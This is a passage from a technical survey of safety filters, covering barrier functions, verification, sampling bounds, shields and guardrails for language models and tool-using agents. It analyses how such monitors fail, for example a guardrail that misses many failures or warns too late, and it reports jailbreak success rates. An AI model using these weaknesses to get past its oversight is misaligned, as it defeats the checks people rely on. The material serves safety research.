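Suppose the filter uses the cautious barrier function h = d − v²/5 and a learned model that predicts the vehicle's acceleration to within 0.5 m/s². The equation ḋ = −v has no error because it defines speed, so the margin depends only on the acceleration error and the slope of h with respect to v. That slope has size 2v/5, which is at most 8 for speeds up to 20 m/s, so the margin is 8 × 0.5 = 4 m/s. At 90 m and 20 m/s, with α(h) = h, the margin raises the required braking from 1.25 to 1.75 m/s², an increase equal to the model's largest possible error.

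The margin increases the braking that the filter requires. On the edge of the cautious set at 20 m/s, the filter requires 3 m/s², which the brakes can deliver. With h = d − v²/10, it would require 5.5 m/s² on the edge, more than the brakes can deliver. Using a single L for all speeds can also make the required braking higher than necessary. At 2 m/s on the edge of the cautious set, a margin of 4 m/s would require braking at 7.5 m/s². Using the slope at that speed, 0.8, reduces the margin to 0.4 m/s and the required braking to 3 m/s².

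Data alone can't establish ε, because they give the model's error only at the recorded states. Suppose the error depends only on speed, the largest error in testing was 0.2 m/s², and every speed in the range is within 3 m/s of a tested one. If the error changes by at most 0.1 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed, the error is at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 m/s² across the range. But that limit on the rate of change is an assumption, which further tests could refute but never prove. The bound may also fail for another car of the same type because, as Wabersich and colleagues point out, such cars differ in manufacturing tolerances, wear and replacement parts.

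A filter that simulates a backup controller needs a much larger margin than one that looks a single step ahead. If errors can grow by 10% per step, the error after 50 simulated steps can reach

ε(1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁴⁹) ≈ 1,164ε.

A one-step filter avoids this growth because it measures the state again before each prediction.

Choosing ε is even harder for a model learned from camera images, because the numbers in its state have no physical units. Seo and Bajcsy give the example of a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, where the result depends on oil that is invisible to the camera. Their model predicts a probability distribution over next states. They treat other distributions as plausible if they are close enough to the predicted one by the statistical distance used in training, and they exclude states that look unlike the training data. The filter then plans for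 the worst plausible outcome.

They set the threshold for "close enough" by *conformal prediction*, which doesn't require a formula for how the errors are distributed. In its basic form, an engineer sets aside 999 transitions not used in training, ranks them by prediction error and uses the tenth-largest error as the threshold. If a new transition comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it exceeds the threshold is at most 1%.

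A risk of 1% per step adds up over a long run. The engineer can instead rank 999 complete runs by their worst error, which gives a risk of 1% per run but requires far more data. Both guarantees depend on new data coming from the same source as the old. A new planner, or the filter itself, can break this condition by taking the system to states that the old planner rarely visited.

In a separate robot experiment, Seo and Bajcsy used the worst plausible outcome to choose among actions that a learned policy proposed, and the success rate rose from 35% to 70%. This supports the method but does not prove that any set is invariant.

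### Training a certificate

Engineers can also train a neural network to represent h itself. They sample many states and adjust the network to reduce a total penalty, which grows whenever

- h(x) ≥ 0 at a state outside the constraint set;
- h(x) < 0 at a state that the safe set should include;
- h(next state) < (1 − γ)h(x) at a state where h(x) ≥ 0.

Without the penalty for leaving out wanted states, the network could output −1 everywhere. It would then meet the other two conditions, but its safe set would be empty.

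Engineers train a network to represent the safety value function by penalizing the difference between the two sides of the function's discounted recursion. If this difference is at most r at every state, the learned function is within r/(1 − λ) of the exact solution, where λ is the discount factor. For λ = 0.99, a difference of 1 cm allows an error of up to 1 m. Training measures the difference only at sampled states, so it may be larger elsewhere.

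Even a total penalty of zero shows only that the conditions hold at the sampled states. If violations fill 1% of the region, 100 random samples have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing them all. Training makes the samples even less informative, because it removes violations at those states in particular. Kushwaha and Biron list as an open problem whether learned Lyapunov certificates are valid under both approximation error and a change in the data. They see systems with many variables, or with variables that can't be observed directly, as the main obstacle to wider use.

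### Checking every state in a region

For a fixed planner π, the barrier condition holds if

c(x) = h(F(x, π(x))) − (1 − γ)h(x)

is nonnegative at every state in the safe set. A verifier can prove this with a grid if it knows how quickly c can change. Suppose c changes by at most M per unit of distance and the verifier divides each axis, of length 1, into cells 0.01 wide. With n axes, every state is within 0.005√n of the centre of a cell. If c is at least 0.005M√n at every centre, it is nonnegative everywhere.

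The number of points grows as it does for the safety value function, from 10⁴ in two dimensions to 10²⁰ in ten. At a million checks per second, the two-dimensional proof takes a hundredth of a second and the ten-dimensional one about three million years.

Verification software does better by checking whole boxes of states. It computes limits on the network's output that hold for every input in a box, and divides the box if the limits are too loose. For example, for the system x_{k+1} = x_k − 0.5x_k on the interval from −1 to 1, a crude calculation bounds the two terms separately. The first lies between −1 and 1 and the second between −0.5 and 0.5, so the next state lies between −1.5 and 1.5, which is too loose to show that the state stays in the interval. If the software splits the interval at zero, the same calculation puts the next state between −0.5 and 1 for the right half and between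 −1 and 0.5 for the left. Both ranges lie inside the original interval, so it is invariant. The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of variables, but large boxes are often enough where the system behaves simply.

Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, use this kind of software to find invariant sets for finished controllers. They have in mind a regulator who receives a neural controller from a vendor and can't retrain it. They treat the controller and the controlled machine as one function that maps each state to the next. If the software proves that this function maps a box into itself, the box is invariant, because the same argument applies at every later step.

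A strongly nonlinear system is unlikely to have a box-shaped invariant set, so Song and colleagues change the coordinates. They train an *invertible neural network*, which maps each state to a unique point in a new space and can map it back exactly. In the new space they fix a cube centred on the origin and adjust the network until the cube appears to be invariant. The training penalizes any trajectory that leaves a slightly smaller cube within three steps. The training points are random points inside the cube and on its surface, points that an optimizer chose because they stray furthest, and difficult surface points from earlier rounds. Song and colleagues then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that every point in the cube stays in it after one step. If the proof succeeds, the cube corresponds to a curved invariant set in the original coordinates.

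The method found such a set for all 45 controllers tested: 20 for a pendulum, 20 for a pole balanced on a cart, and five for a simplified aircraft that takes off vertically. Another method, which normally retrains the controller along with its certificate, found none when it had to leave the controller unchanged. It was not designed for fixed controllers, so the comparison is not very informative. The systems had only two to six state variables, and the controllers had at most 128 neurons.

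The invariant sets for the aircraft had only 0.016% to 0.025% of the volume that experts had asked for. They still extended reasonably far along most axes, which means that they were thin and curved. On average they filled about 0.3% of the smallest box that could contain them. An operator could therefore start the aircraft with many different speeds and positions, but only in particular combinations.

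An invariant set is also not necessarily safe. For the cart and pole, all 20 sets extended beyond the experts' preferred range along at least two of the four axes, in one case to more than four times the preferred width. If the preferred range had been the constraint set, none of these sets would have proved the system safe. A regulator must therefore check separately that the set contains no unacceptable state. Song and colleagues divide time into steps but leave the state space continuous, so they need no grid of states. The regulator must still allow for movement between steps, and the proof assumes the model of the machine is correct.

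### Checking a sample

Sampling needs far fewer checks. One draws N states independently from some distribution and tests the condition at each. If the condition fails with probability p, all N tests pass with probability (1 − p)^N. After N tests without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/N. For example, 3,000 successful tests give a limit of 0.1%. This limit does not depend on the number of variables, so 3,000 successful tests give the same limit in ten dimensions.

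Computer scientists call such a result *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. "Probably" refers to the 95% confidence and "approximately" to the remaining 0.1%. The tests have to use fresh samples, because a network may satisfy the condition at its training states and nowhere else. The *scenario approach* allows the same samples to be used for choosing the certificate and testing it, if choosing it is a convex optimization problem. With d adjustable coefficients and N samples, the expected probability of a violation is at most d/(N + 1). For 20 coefficients and 9,999 samples, that is 0.2%. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so this bound does not apply.

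Even with a limit of 0.1% on bad states, more than 0.1% of runs may fail, because the planner may steer the system towards those states. Sampling complete runs is safer. After 10,000 one-hour runs without a failure, the probability of failure in another such run is at most about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Neither limit covers runs longer than an hour.

These bounds depend on the distribution the samples were drawn from. Suppose tests bound a self-driving car's risk of failure at 0.3% per trip, and 0.5% of the test trips were on ice. If the car then moves to a town where 40% of trips are on ice, icy trips become 80 times as common. All the failures may happen on ice, so the bound rises to 80 × 0.3% = 24%. In general, if no situation becomes more than ρ times as likely, the risk is at most ρ times the old bound. If the new situation never occurred in the tests, ρ is infinite and the bound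 is useless.

If the model already covers ice, this change doesn't affect exhaustive verification, because the result holds at every state in the region, however often each one occurs. But if the engineers modelled only dry roads, the proof no longer applies to the car. Sampling has an advantage here, because tests on the real car include whatever the equations leave out. A designer can verify the certificate against the model and also test the real system for errors in the model. The filter for a learned planner is the least sensitive to a change in the planner's inputs. Unfamiliar inputs can make the planner useless but not unsafe, as long as the filter's model and sensors remain accurate.

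### Limiting the planner to safe choices

A designer can do without a filter by giving the planner only safe options. The planner chooses from a fixed library of controllers that all keep the same safe set invariant. Switching between them is always safe, so the planner can explore at random during training.

For the vehicle, the library could contain two controllers that always use the highest acceleration the barrier condition permits, one with α(h) = h and the other with α(h) = 5h. Both keep d ≥ v²/10 invariant, but the second brakes later and more abruptly. A planner could learn when passengers prefer each, and its mistakes would not cause a collision as long as the model is accurate. However, the planner can never use a safe action that neither controller would take.

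*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated quadcopter with 14 state variables. A planner trained by reinforcement learning selects the controller's *gains*, the numbers that set how strongly it reacts to errors in position, speed and so on. The paper compares the trained planner with versions that chose gains at random 10%, 30% or 100% of the time, over 40 flights each.

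| Random choices | Average reward (higher is better) | Average number of switches | Largest pitch angle (rad) | Unsafe flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1,873 | 27 | 0.314 | 0 of 40 |
| 10% | −1,914 | 206 | 0.314 | 0 of 40 |
| 30% | −2,143 | 515 | 0.320 | 0 of 40 |
| 100% | −2,353 | 987 | 0.328 | 0 of 40 |

Random choices made the flights less efficient but hardly changed the largest pitch angle. One would expect this if safety came from the library and learning affected only performance. Still, 40 failure-free flights rule out only failure rates above about 7%, at 95% confidence.

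Tsai and colleagues' proof does not establish the invariance that their method needs. They show that each choice of gains gives a stable system with its own Lyapunov function, then conclude that one set is invariant under all of them. But a set invariant under one choice of gains may not be invariant under another, as in Branicky's example of two stable systems. They also define the safe set as all states within a fixed distance of the target, and claim that asymptotic stability makes this set invariant. But Branicky's system A is asymptotically stable and can still move a state from distance 1 to about distance 3 before returning it.

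There are two standard ways to close the gap. The designer can look for a single Lyapunov function that decreases under every set of gains in the library. Its sublevel sets are then invariant under any switching, if they are large enough to absorb the effect of the moving target. For linear error dynamics like the quadcopter's, the search for a quadratic function of this kind is a convex problem that a computer can solve, though for some libraries none exists. The designer can also calculate a minimum time between switches. Tsai and colleagues made the planner hold each choice for a fixed number of steps, which may be why even random switching was harmless, but they did not derive that number from the Lyapunov functions.

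## Safe sets learned from a language model's text and internal states

Every proof so far starts from a list of state variables, but it is not obvious what those variables should be for a language model. Some researchers define the state as the text written so far or the model's internal activity, and call a state unsafe if the text is harmful. Others define the unsafe set as states of the outside world, such as a crash or an overspent budget, and treat text as the agent's sensor for observing that world.

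### Filtering the next token

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding program draws one and appends it. If the text is the state x and the token t is the action, the system is

x_{k+1} = x_k followed by t_k.

Unlike a model of a car, this one is exact. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, place a barrier filter called CBF-LLM between the probabilities and the draw. Their goal is positive text, so they build h from a classifier that scores text as positive, neutral or negative. h is the positive score minus the larger of the other two. A token stays available only if

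h(x followed by t) ≥ c·h(x), with 0 ≤ c ≤ 1,

which is the discrete barrier condition with c in place of 1 − γ. The filter sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that no other distribution that meets the condition is closer to the original, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

If h starts nonnegative and some token always passes, h never becomes negative. The paper does not prove that some token always passes. Letting the model end the text at any point would guarantee this, as long as ending it does not change the score, but the answer might then break off mid-sentence. This option is similar to the payment agent's, which can always send nothing.

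The experiment ran Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, on 50 five-token openings from Reddit posts. The unfiltered model had continued each of these openings in a non-positive way. Another language model graded the results.

| c | Tokens rejected per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| 0 | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
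| 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

When c = 1, no token may lower the score, and one reply degenerated into a string of cheerful hashtags. For smaller c, the grader rated the text only moderately more positive than text generated without the filter. The invariance proof applies to the classifier's score, and a second judge may rate the text differently.

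The classifier was also trained on whole texts, while the filter applies it to fragments. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a strict filter would block before the second half. They address this by checking several tokens at once. With blocks of three tokens, the filter produced no non-positive texts. An unconstrained method that picks the best of K candidate blocks produced 30% non-positive texts with K = 2 and none with K = 5. Checking less often is harmless if nobody reads the text until it is finished, but a vehicle that becomes unsafe between checks can cause harm before the next one.

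### Steering hidden states

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a vector of numbers, its *hidden state*. *BARRIERSTEER* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) defines the barrier on these hidden states, which avoids running a separate classifier on every candidate token. It trains small neural networks b₁, …, b_K so that all are nonnegative on hidden states from harmless responses and at least one is negative on those from harmful responses. The labels apply to whole responses, so even the innocuous opening words of a harmful response count as unsafe.

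BarrierSteer omits the usual training penalty for violating the barrier condition because it assumes the dynamics ż = u, where z is the hidden state. The filter can then move z in any direction at any speed, so for a single b some u satisfies the condition wherever the gradient of b is nonzero. The proposed action is the change from the previous token's hidden state to the current one, and the filter applies the closest change that satisfies

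∇b · u ≥ −αb.

By the comparison argument, a hidden state that starts in the safe set stays there, and one that starts outside approaches it exponentially. This theorem holds in continuous time, but the software makes one jump per token. Suppose the hidden state were a single number z, with b = 1 − z² and α = 1. At z = 0.5 the condition allows a change of up to 0.75, which takes z to 1.25, outside the safe set. Checking b at the new state would catch this. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their dynamics are a simplification and that the guarantee covers hidden states, not the meaning of the text.

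In tests, the method blocked almost all attacks. The attack success rates below are averages over nine methods of tricking a model into answering 80 harmful requests not used in training. The last two columns give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Maths before (%) | Maths after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (June 2024) | 19.5 | 0.0 | 74.2 | 73.6 |
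| Ministral 8B (October 2024) | 51.2 | 1.1 | 64.2 | 64.6 |
| Llama 2 7B (July 2023) | 6.1 | 0.4 | 20.9 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2 1.5B (June 2024) | 23.9 | 0.7 | 24.9 | 9.7 |

The smallest model lost more than half its accuracy in mathematics, although its score on a general knowledge test fell by only about one point. All nine attack methods are older than BarrierSteer, so the results are weak evidence of how well it resists an attacker who optimizes against the barrier.

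Raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the average attack success rate on Qwen2 from 5% to zero. A larger α loosens the condition inside the safe set and requires a faster return only outside it. Much of the protection therefore probably comes from stability, which pulls hidden states back after they have left the set, rather than from invariance, which keeps them from leaving.

Tran and colleagues also trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm. Without the barriers, Qwen2 gave harmful responses 22.8% of the time. Enforcing all 14 reduced this to 1.8%, but enforcing only the two most violated at each step reduced it only to 10.6%, which was worse than enforcing any one barrier alone.

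### Steering one token through the layers

Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, look inside a single pass through the model. Their time variable is depth, and their state is the position of every token's vector as it moves through the layers, which they approximate as a continuous flow. They add one token in front of the prompt and let a controller steer it. The last token's vector determines the next word, so the barrier function is

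h = threshold − toxicity,

where a classifier scores the toxicity of the text with that word added.

Moving the first token immediately changes the last token's velocity, but not its position. This happens through *attention*, the mechanism by which tokens influence one another. The vehicle with h = d has the same structure, and the remedy is again to differentiate twice. The paper concludes that, for almost every choice of attention weights, any twice-differentiable toxicity score gives a valid barrier function, as long as its gradient is nonzero on the edge of the safe set and just outside it.

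If the theorem holds for nearly any smooth score, it also holds for one that measures rhyme or rewards toxicity. The theorem is about how much the first token can influence the last one, and it is not evidence that the classifier detects harm.

The argument about influence also has a gap. Silvestre and colleagues prove that at any one state, almost every choice of weights lets the first token change the last token's velocity in every direction. This doesn't imply that a single model with fixed weights has enough influence at every state where it might be needed, as invariance requires.

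In fact, the first token's influence on the last is limited. Every token's vector lies on an ellipsoid, a closed and bounded surface, so some position of the first token pushes the last one away from the threshold as hard as possible, and no small movement from there can increase that push. Suppose attention can push the last token away from the threshold at a speed of at most 1, while the feedforward layer, which processes each token separately, pushes it towards the threshold at a speed of 10. The last token then crosses the threshold whatever the first one does. "Almost every" is therefore too strong, and a designer would have to check how much influence the first token has in the model in question.

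The paper does not specify how to design the controller and reports no experiments. Its proof covers only one pass. Once the new word joins the prompt, the next pass starts from a new state that may lie outside the safe set. An October 2026 follow-up, *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), makes sufficient influence a condition that someone has to certify. It proves that, for suitable starting states, the text keeps a minimum distance from the toxicity threshold, and illustrates the result on a small simulated transformer.

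### Text as a sensor

Pandya and colleagues define failure by its consequences and express it as a margin ℓ(s), where s is the true state of the world. For a car, ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent it is the budget minus the total in the cart.

The agent receives only a text description of s. Its *latent state* z encodes its recent observations and actions, and the *latent safe set* contains every z from which some policy avoids failure from then on. One text can fit several states of the world, as when a shopping page omits a delivery fee that could be $5 or $50. A cautious definition would require the policy to avoid failure in both cases. Pandya and colleagues note this, but for simplicity they treat each z as a single estimate of the world.

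Their guardrail, ReGuard, learns a function Q(z, a), the safety value that remains after action a. This one function provides the whole filter:

- The monitor raises an alarm if Q(z, a) ≤ 0 for the agent's proposed action.
- The recovery policy chooses the action with the largest Q.
- A switch applies the agent's action if there is no alarm and the recovery action if there is.

The training rule is the discounted recursion for the safety value function,

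Q(z, a) = (1 − λ)ℓ(s′) + λ min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) },

where primes mark the next step and λ = 0.99. For driving, Pandya and colleagues add the finish line to the rule, so that a positive value means the car can reach it safely.

The equation behind this rule averages the value over possible next observations instead of taking the worst case. If an action has a 90% chance of leading to a value of 10 and a 10% chance of leading to −5, the average is 8.5, so the action counts as safe even though it leads to failure one time in ten. This doesn't matter in the driving simulator, which has no randomness, but it would matter on a real road.

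ReGuard is a fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from September 2024, and its output scores for tokens serve as the values of Q. Pandya and colleagues restrict the choice to the original model's most likely tokens, which together carry 90% of the probability. This replaces the usual training penalty for drifting from normal language, which would shift the values so that their sign lost its meaning. Training for the driving task took 66 hours on one graphics card, compared with one hour for a version that receives the true state as numbers.

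### Driving by multiple choice

The simulated car moves at a constant 10 m/s, has a turning radius of 12 m and must pass two round obstacles. Every half second, the driving model receives a description of distances and angles and outputs "left", "straight" or "right". The table shows how often each model reached the finish line or failed when it drove by itself. Unlike the five general-purpose models, ReGuard and the true-state version were trained for the task.

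| Model | Success (%) | Failure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Version that receives the true state | 85.2 | 13.2 |
| ReGuard | 77.3 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning (August 2025) | 39.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 31.7 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 23.4 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) | 22.8 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (September 2024) | 22.3 | 72.5 |

ReGuard performed almost as well as the version with the true state, so the text kept most of the information needed for safe driving. The comparison with general-purpose models is dated. Pandya and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, but the newest model in the comparison is GPT-5, which had almost no time to reason.

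ReGuard's monitor performed much worse than its recovery policy. To test the monitor, the experimenters let an action go ahead and then gave control to the recovery policy. The monitor correctly approved 99% of the actions from which the policy recovered, but it flagged only 56% of those that ended in failure and wrongly predicted recovery for the other 44%.

Yet the monitor's classification of states as safe or unsafe matched the true-state version's almost perfectly (an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect). Both results can hold because the best possible driver can stay safe from some states where ReGuard cannot. The Simplex architecture avoids this mismatch by testing each state against the safe set of the controller that will take over.

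### An alarm that comes too late

In the next experiment, ReGuard supervised three open-weight language models of increasing size and intervened only when its monitor predicted failure. The same guardrail gave the highest success rate with all three, without retraining.

The main alternative was a version of Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped at each alarm, and a car moving at 10 m/s cannot stop instantly. Its success rate was no higher than without a guardrail. Pandya and colleagues then added a recovery policy that had achieved 81.9% success when driving alone, but the success rate still did not improve substantially.

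This is because the classifier has learned the constraint set, while recovery requires the safe set. On the scale used in the prompts, the obstacles have a radius of 10 m. A car heading for the centre of one has to start turning at least 8.4 m from its edge, because √(18.4² + 12²) ≈ 22, the sum of the obstacle's radius and the car's 12 m turning radius. The car travels 5 m in each half-second step, so a classifier that looks one step ahead gives no warning until the car is within 5 m, which is too late to avoid a crash.

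### Shopping and giving advice

The shopping agent starts with up to ten items in the cart, a budget of $50 and at most five removals before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each kept seven of eight test carts within budget, and the untrained 1B model kept five. A difference of two carts is weak evidence, and the task can be solved exactly without learning by removing the most expensive items first. If the total is still above $50 after five such removals, no policy could have succeeded. The test does show that a small model can learn this kind of foresight from a web page's text.

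In the third environment, ReGuard gives advice in full sentences to a simulated driver played by Llama 3.1 8B. One version of the driver has no special instructions, and another does the opposite of the advice unless the advice sounds particularly urgent.

| When ReGuard gives advice | Driver | Comparison | Success in comparison (%) | Success with ReGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | ordinary | advice from the untrained 1B model | 82.4 | 84.9 |
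| Every step | contrary | advice from the untrained 1B model | 42.9 | 53.3 |
| After an alarm | ordinary | no advice | 44.9 | 64.2 |
| After an alarm | contrary | no advice | 26.4 | 41.6 |

ReGuard's prompt already contained the right action, taken from the version with the true state, so this experiment measures whether it can phrase advice persuasively, not whether it can work out what to do. With the contrary driver, it learned to stress the danger and write the recommended action in capitals. It also intervened in 72% of steps, and a real driver might soon ignore advice that emphatic and frequent.

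### Refusal and recovery

Refusal, like a halt, is safe only in some states, so Pandya and colleagues argue that a guardrail needs a recovery policy. Refusal is never safe for the simulated car, and it is safe for the shopping agent only if the cart is already within budget, since checkout happens whether or not the agent acts. In both cases, a guardrail that only blocks actions can prevent new mistakes but cannot return the system to safety.

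The argument is much weaker for a payment agent with no charges pending, because it can safely do nothing. A learned recovery policy may take actions that nobody requested, and ReGuard's policy overestimates its own abilities. Recovery is worth the risk here only when doing nothing would cause harm, as when a subscription renews at midnight.

Recovery training also needs a simulator that reproduces real consequences, and it must be repeated when the definition of failure changes. Robotics researchers face a similar problem with filters built on camera images. The method in *When World Models Lie* (2026) has to learn even the margin ℓ, using observations labelled as failures. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests a single filter that accepts its constraint as a sentence. This filter performed about as well as filters trained for one constraint each, but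 it does worse on unfamiliar constraints and does not guarantee that the system obeys the sentence.

In theory, the states with a nonnegative value form the largest safe set, and ReGuard's filter intervenes only when necessary. This assumes that Q is exact, that each latent state identifies the true state of the world, and that the next state is certain. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for the trained network, but they suggest that conformal prediction could supply a statistical one after training. A valid upper bound on ReGuard's risk in the driving test is unlikely to be lower than the 18.8% failure rate they measured.

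## Risk bounds for tool-using agents from logged data

Nobody can test ReGuard's value function on every text an agent might read, but a shorter description of the state makes it possible to check every state. If the state is a list of ten yes/no facts, for example, it has at most 1,024 values, and engineers can use old logs to count how often each action led from one value to another.

### Shields on finite states

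A *shield* is a safety filter for a system with finitely many states. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) by solving a game between the agent and its environment. The designer supplies the safety rules and a coarse description of everything the environment might do. An algorithm then finds the states from which the agent can always obey the rules by repeatedly eliminating the others, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to the states that remain.

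The example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, users draw up to 1 litre per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. If the valve opened at 94 litres and nobody drew water, the tank could be full three seconds later, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. The game has 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

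The shield can give the planner a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the planner has chosen it. Replacement also works with a planner that is already trained, but the shield must stay on after training because the planner may never learn to avoid unsafe choices. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if some environment that fits the coarse description could then cause a violation, whatever the planner did next. The proof does not cover environments that do not fit the description.

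This kind of shield treats a one-in-a-million outcome like a likely one. If tools occasionally fail, stopping may be the only action it allows the agent. It is often more practical to limit the probability of harm during a task, but this requires knowing the probability of each outcome, which engineers rarely do. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield built on simple estimates can exceed its safety limit. They instead use a set of plausible probabilities for each action.

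The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues keeps a risk budget. Suppose 5% remains, and an action leads with probability at most 0.1 to a state that needs a budget of 30%, and otherwise to a state that needs 2%. In the worst case the action uses 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%, so the shield permits it. They prove that, for the given set of probabilities, the shield admits exactly the safe policies.

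### Replacing the transcript with a few facts

Baheri and Wei build a shield from the logs agents produce in ordinary use. Engineers choose yes/no facts, called *predicates*, such as whether the agent can write files or is in a protected directory. They also sort tool calls into a finite number of types. If the harm a call can do depends on its arguments, the types or predicates must reflect that. For example, deleting a production file and deleting a temporary one may need separate types.

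For each state, the shield lists the permitted actions, which always include HALT. If the agent proposes anything else, the software can end the task or ask the agent to try again. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Markov abstraction | given the current facts and the action, the rest of the transcript does not affect the probabilities of what happens next | "account verified" is true, but a check from last year is less reliable than one from today |
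| Absorbing harm | an unsafe state stays unsafe | a restart clears the record of a wrong payment |
| Safe halt | HALT always leads to a safe end, unless harm has already occurred | a standing order keeps paying |
| Controller independence | the environment responds to a call in the same way whoever makes it | a website shows different prices to different agents |

The engineers must also list every state that could follow each action in each state. Omitting one invalidates the guarantee, although an unnecessary entry only makes the bound less precise. The software must be able to determine whether each predicate is true, and Ray notes that this is doubtful when the answer comes from a fallible classifier.

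### From counts to a bound

An agent's own behaviour can bias estimates of an outcome's probability that are based on its frequency in the logs. Suppose a call fails half the time and the agent repeats it until it succeeds. The failure rate in a single log then averages only 31%, because the agent stops at the first success.

Baheri and Wei prevent this problem by fixing a number n₀ for each state–action pair before looking at the logs. They use the first n₀ outcomes and discard the rest. If the logs contain fewer than n₀ outcomes for a pair, the method assumes nothing about their probabilities, so any listed outcome could have probability 1.

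Otherwise, the method treats a set of probabilities as plausible if the absolute differences from the observed frequencies add up to at most

β = √[(2/n₀) ln((2^k − 2)R/δ)].

Here k is the number of listed outcomes, R is the number of state-action pairs with more than one listed outcome, and δ is the accepted chance that the logged frequencies are off by more than β for at least one of those pairs. An action with only one listed outcome needs no data, and its β is zero. Moving probability between outcomes lowers one term and raises another, so the sum of absolute differences counts the move twice. In the worst plausible case, then, at most β/2 of the probability moves from the least risky outcomes to the riskiest.

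The bound V̄ then comes from *value iteration*, which works backwards from the end of the task. With no calls left, V̄₀ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. With j calls left, in any state that is neither unsafe nor halted,

V̄_j(s) = max over permitted a of max over plausible q of Σ q(s′)V̄_{j−1}(s′),

where s′ ranges over the possible next states and q(s′) is the probability of each. With probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, V̄_T at the starting state limits the risk of harm within T calls for every controller that obeys the shield. A controller may remember the whole transcript or act at random, but it can't do worse than the worst permitted action at every step. An operator can therefore replace the language model without recomputing the bound.

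### A two-state example

Suppose the payment agent is in state W until it sends money to a wrong account, and in state H from then on. HALT ends the task. A task lasts at most ten calls, δ is 5%, and n₀ is 10,000 for both kinds of payment.

| Action | Listed next states | Logged outcomes | Largest plausible chance of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up an invoice | W | not needed | 0 |
| pay one invoice | W or H | 20 wrong payments in 10,000 | 1.68% |
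| pay in bulk | W or H | none | 100% |

For single payments, k = 2 and R = 2, so

β = √[(2/10,000) ln(2 × 2/0.05)] ≈ 0.0296.

Half of this is 1.48%, and adding it to the observed 0.2% gives 1.68%. Bulk payments never appear in the logs, so a shield that permits them has a bound of 100%.

Once the shield forbids bulk payments, the worst controller pays single invoices as often as it can. The bound on its risk is 1.68% for one call, 1.68% + 98.32% × 1.68% = 3.33% for two, and 15.6% for ten. If the engineers had used the observed error rate of 0.2% instead, they would have calculated 2.0% for ten calls. To certify a risk of 5% for ten calls, they would need about 226,000 logged payments with the same error rate. Alternatively, they could limit the task to three calls.

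Most of the 15.6% comes from the formula for β, which is loose for rare events. According to Baheri and Wei, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which suit rare events better. Under the Markov assumption, such an interval would limit the risk to at most about 0.31% per payment and 3% for ten calls.

If the engineers forgot to list H as a possible result of a bulk payment, the call would have one listed outcome and a β of zero. The bound would then not include the danger, however many logs they had.

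### Choosing what to forbid

A shield that permits only HALT has a risk bound of zero but is useless. Baheri and Wei therefore start by permitting every action, then forbid one at a time until the bound falls within the risk budget. They favour removals that leave the goal reachable and that reduce risk the most relative to how often a competent agent needs the action. Without this weighting, the easiest way to meet the budget would often be to block the few moves that lead away from the start.

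This procedure may not find the least restrictive shield, but it can use the same logs that certify the result, because all the confidence sets contain the true probabilities at once with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever shield the engineers choose.

### Tests against a known answer

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid whose true probabilities they knew. The agent had up to 16 moves to get from one corner to the opposite one, around an unsafe block of nine cells in the middle. 16% of moves slipped. Without a shield, the worst controller was almost certain to enter the block. A shield built from 12,000 logged episodes had a certified risk of 0.072, within its budget of 0.10. The exact worst-case risk was 0.009, so the bound was valid but eight times the exact value.

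They then repeated the process with 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sizes. The true risk stayed below the certificate every time. The average true risk rose from 0.002 at the smaller size to 0.008 at the larger, because more data shrank the confidence sets and so let the shield permit more actions.

Discarding data made the shield more restrictive. It forbade 50.5% of the available state-action pairs, but would have forbidden 25.5% if it could have used every sample.

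### A hazard missing from the logs

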